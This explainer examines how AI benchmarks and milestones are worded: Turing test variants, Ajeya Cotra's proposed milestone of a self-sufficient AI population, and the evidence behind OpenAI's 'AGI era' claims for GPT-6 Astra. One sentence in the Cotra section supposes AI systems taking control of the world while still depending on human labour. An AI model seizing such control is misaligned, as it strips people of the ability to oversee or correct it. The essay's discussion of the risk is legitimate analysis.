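Jo and Wilson answer two objections. Some engineers regard benchmarks as quick tools for improving a product and don't need a theory of what the score means. Jo and Wilson reply that stating the assumptions needn't slow anyone down, and helps prevent people outside the team from misreading the score. This is persuasive for published scores, though a team choosing between two prompts can reasonably skip that step. Others care only whether a benchmark predicts real-world results. Jo and Wilson agree that those results are the final test, but think an explicit theory helps show what a benchmark is predicting.

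### How to word a milestone

Milestones also need careful wording, because people will look for the easiest way to satisfy it. In 1984 a publisher released *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a book of odd prose and poems credited to a program called Racter. Anyone waiting for "the first book written by a computer" had to accept it or change the wording.

The best-known case is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Others later turned this prediction into a pass mark of fooling 30% of judges.

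| Version | Conversation | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | Five minutes | Fool at least 30% of judges | Fooled 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Five minutes, with a person and a model at the same time | Do at least as well as chance (50%) when the judge must pick the human | Judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time |
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet, made in 2002 | Two hours per judge with each candidate | Fool at least two of three judges, and rank at least as human as two of three real people | Open until 2029 |

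Eugene Goostman was a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English, his second language. After an event at the Royal Society in London, the organisers from the University of Reading announced that it had passed the Turing test. Much of its success came from the persona. A strange or ignorant answer normally suggests a machine, but it is unsurprising from a boy with limited English, so the judges lost their best evidence. The result was also barely above the pass mark. With only 30 judges, the true rate at which it fooled people could have been as low as 17%.

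Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* set a much harder standard, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in the same session. GPT-4.5 met that standard, but it too had help from a persona, that of a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without the persona, judges picked it as the human only 36% of the time. Judges also took ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time. A pass mark of 30% is therefore not far above what a program with no understanding can achieve.

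The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Their rules require 24 hours of interviews, and a two-hour interview may expose a persona that would fool a judge for five minutes. The weakness is that there are only three judges. If a computer had an independent one-in-four chance of fooling each judge, it would fool at least two of them about 16% of the time. The ranking rule lowers the chance of a lucky pass, but more judges would lower it further.

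These versions measure whether people can tell a machine from a person, rather than measuring intelligence directly. How hard people get to try depends on the wording of each version.

Ajeya Cotra proposed a very different milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, at the start of 2026. She thinks the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) "practically begs to be watered down", citing the policy writer Dean Ball, who had recently described Claude Opus 4.5 as basically AGI. Her alternative is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, together with their chips, power stations and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

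This milestone is hard to meet with a token demonstration, because every part of the chain has to work. AI systems that could run a chip factory but not mine the quartz for its silicon would eventually run out of chips. A film of a robot repairing a power line would not show that the milestone had been met. Cotra thinks an AI population that meets it might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. She expects many people who say AGI has already arrived to find that forecast absurd, and she sees this as an advantage because a good milestone should expose real disagreement.

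The milestone is better for comparing forecasts than for deciding when to act. Nobody can test it by removing the humans, so observers would have to judge from how many jobs in the chain people still do. Cotra expects a period when it is unclear whether the milestone has been reached. It could also come too late to serve as a warning, since she accepts that AI systems might take control of the world while they still depended on people for physical work.

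### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Android Authority noted that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI. Cotra quotes the company's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition combines claims of reliability, generality and superiority to humans.

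| Evidence offered | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A video in which Astra formats a contract, builds a 3D game and books a tennis court | Existence claims about those tasks, if nobody helped off camera |
| Help with improving a result about gaps between prime numbers | An existence claim about Astra and its collaborators together |
| Higher scores than GPT-5.6 Sol's: 97.6% against 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, and 64.6% against 22.4% on a test of scientific work | Reliability claims about tasks like those in the tests |
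| 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 | Generality to unfamiliar puzzles of this kind, and a claim to match people at them |

(The benchmark comparisons with Sol come from The Next Web (2026).)

The ARC-AGI-3 result is the best evidence here for generality. Outsiders designed the puzzles, and ARC Prize ran the test on a set that isn't fully public. It had also tested about 500 members of the public, paying them for their time and for each game they completed. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. Leaving out the people who failed raises the human standard, so the comparison isn't biased towards Astra.

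Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attributed Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, Astra's best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when the software kept the model's private reasoning and condensed old moves, a change that had also helped GPT-5.6 Sol. At low reasoning effort, the two scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

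The set-up matters a lot, but it gives no hints about the puzzles, so "prompt optimisation" describes it poorly. Preserving a model's own reasoning seems a fair condition for a claim about what the model can do. The comparison with the older model is less fair. OpenAI's scorecard listed 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol beside Astra's 99.9%, but a Hacker News user pointed out that OpenAI's own note estimated about 30% for Sol in the newer set-up. A rise from 30% to 99.9% is still very large.

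Similar doubts apply to ExploitBench, a security test on which OpenAI reported 100%. The website Noze, in an article on OpenAI's figures, reports that Astra scored 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. If so, the 100% is better evidence of an ability to exploit known flaws than new ones.

The best argument for Brockman's view is that Astra can operate ordinary software. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, he explains that companies used to need special connectors between AI and each program, but a model that can use a computer can work directly in the spreadsheet or web page. That is a real form of generality. ARC Prize also called the model "a noticeable step-function change". Even Cotra, writing before Astra, agreed that people had already built things that were "pretty general and pretty intelligent". In that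 loose sense the AGI era may well have begun, though arguably before Astra.

Under OpenAI's definition, AGI must outperform people at most paid work, and success on closed puzzles doesn't show that. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because ARC Prize's puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world. Hong's tests at Epoch AI provide more direct evidence because they used real tasks. None of the six models tested, including the later GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard expected of an employee. One organisation's tasks can't represent the whole economy, but they are much closer to OpenAI's definition than puzzles are. The evidence supports the claim that Astra was a large advance on many kinds of task, but not the claim that it met OpenAI's definition of AGI.

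### Slow, costly and open to moving goalposts

Strict evidence takes time to gather. First Proof, for example, announced its second round in March 2026 and published the results in June. By the time a careful study of a model appears, its developer may be selling a newer one. Someone who has to prepare for a dangerous capability also can't wait for the study.

The delay shrinks once the procedure exists. First Proof published its results for GPT-6 Astra 41 days after the model's release, and plans another round for January 2027. Some claims also don't have to wait. A company can announce a verified proof at once and report the success rate later, and people preparing for a danger can act on a claim that the capability exists.

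Tests like this mainly require experts' time. Testing GPT-6 Astra on all ten October problems cost $36 in computing, but thirty experts then met for two days to mark the answers from all the systems. Few fields can organise that every few months. First Proof also relies partly on donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose systems it tests. It says the money goes only to scientific and outreach activities, and blind marking makes it hard to favour one company, but a project that depends on the industry might still hesitate to set a test that would embarrass all the companies.

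Much of the evidence in the table is easy to provide, though. A developer already knows how many attempts it made, what they cost and who helped. CRUX's advice to state the capability and publish the logs is similarly easy to follow. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep its prompts secret, but it can then limit itself to claims that don't depend on them.

The complaint about moving goalposts is partly justified, because critics sometimes treat a test as a measure of intelligence only until a machine passes it. ARC Prize avoided this in one respect by saying at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But it describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, and replaces each test as AI masters it. That is a good way to find remaining weaknesses, but it can't establish that AI has reached AGI, since there is always another test to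 come.

People who want a fixed standard for success can write down the task, conditions, judges and pass mark beforehand, then record the result even if it no longer interests them. If they later care about something harder, they can give it a new name. In 2002, Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on two-hour interviews for their Turing test bet, so neither can now ask for shorter or longer ones.
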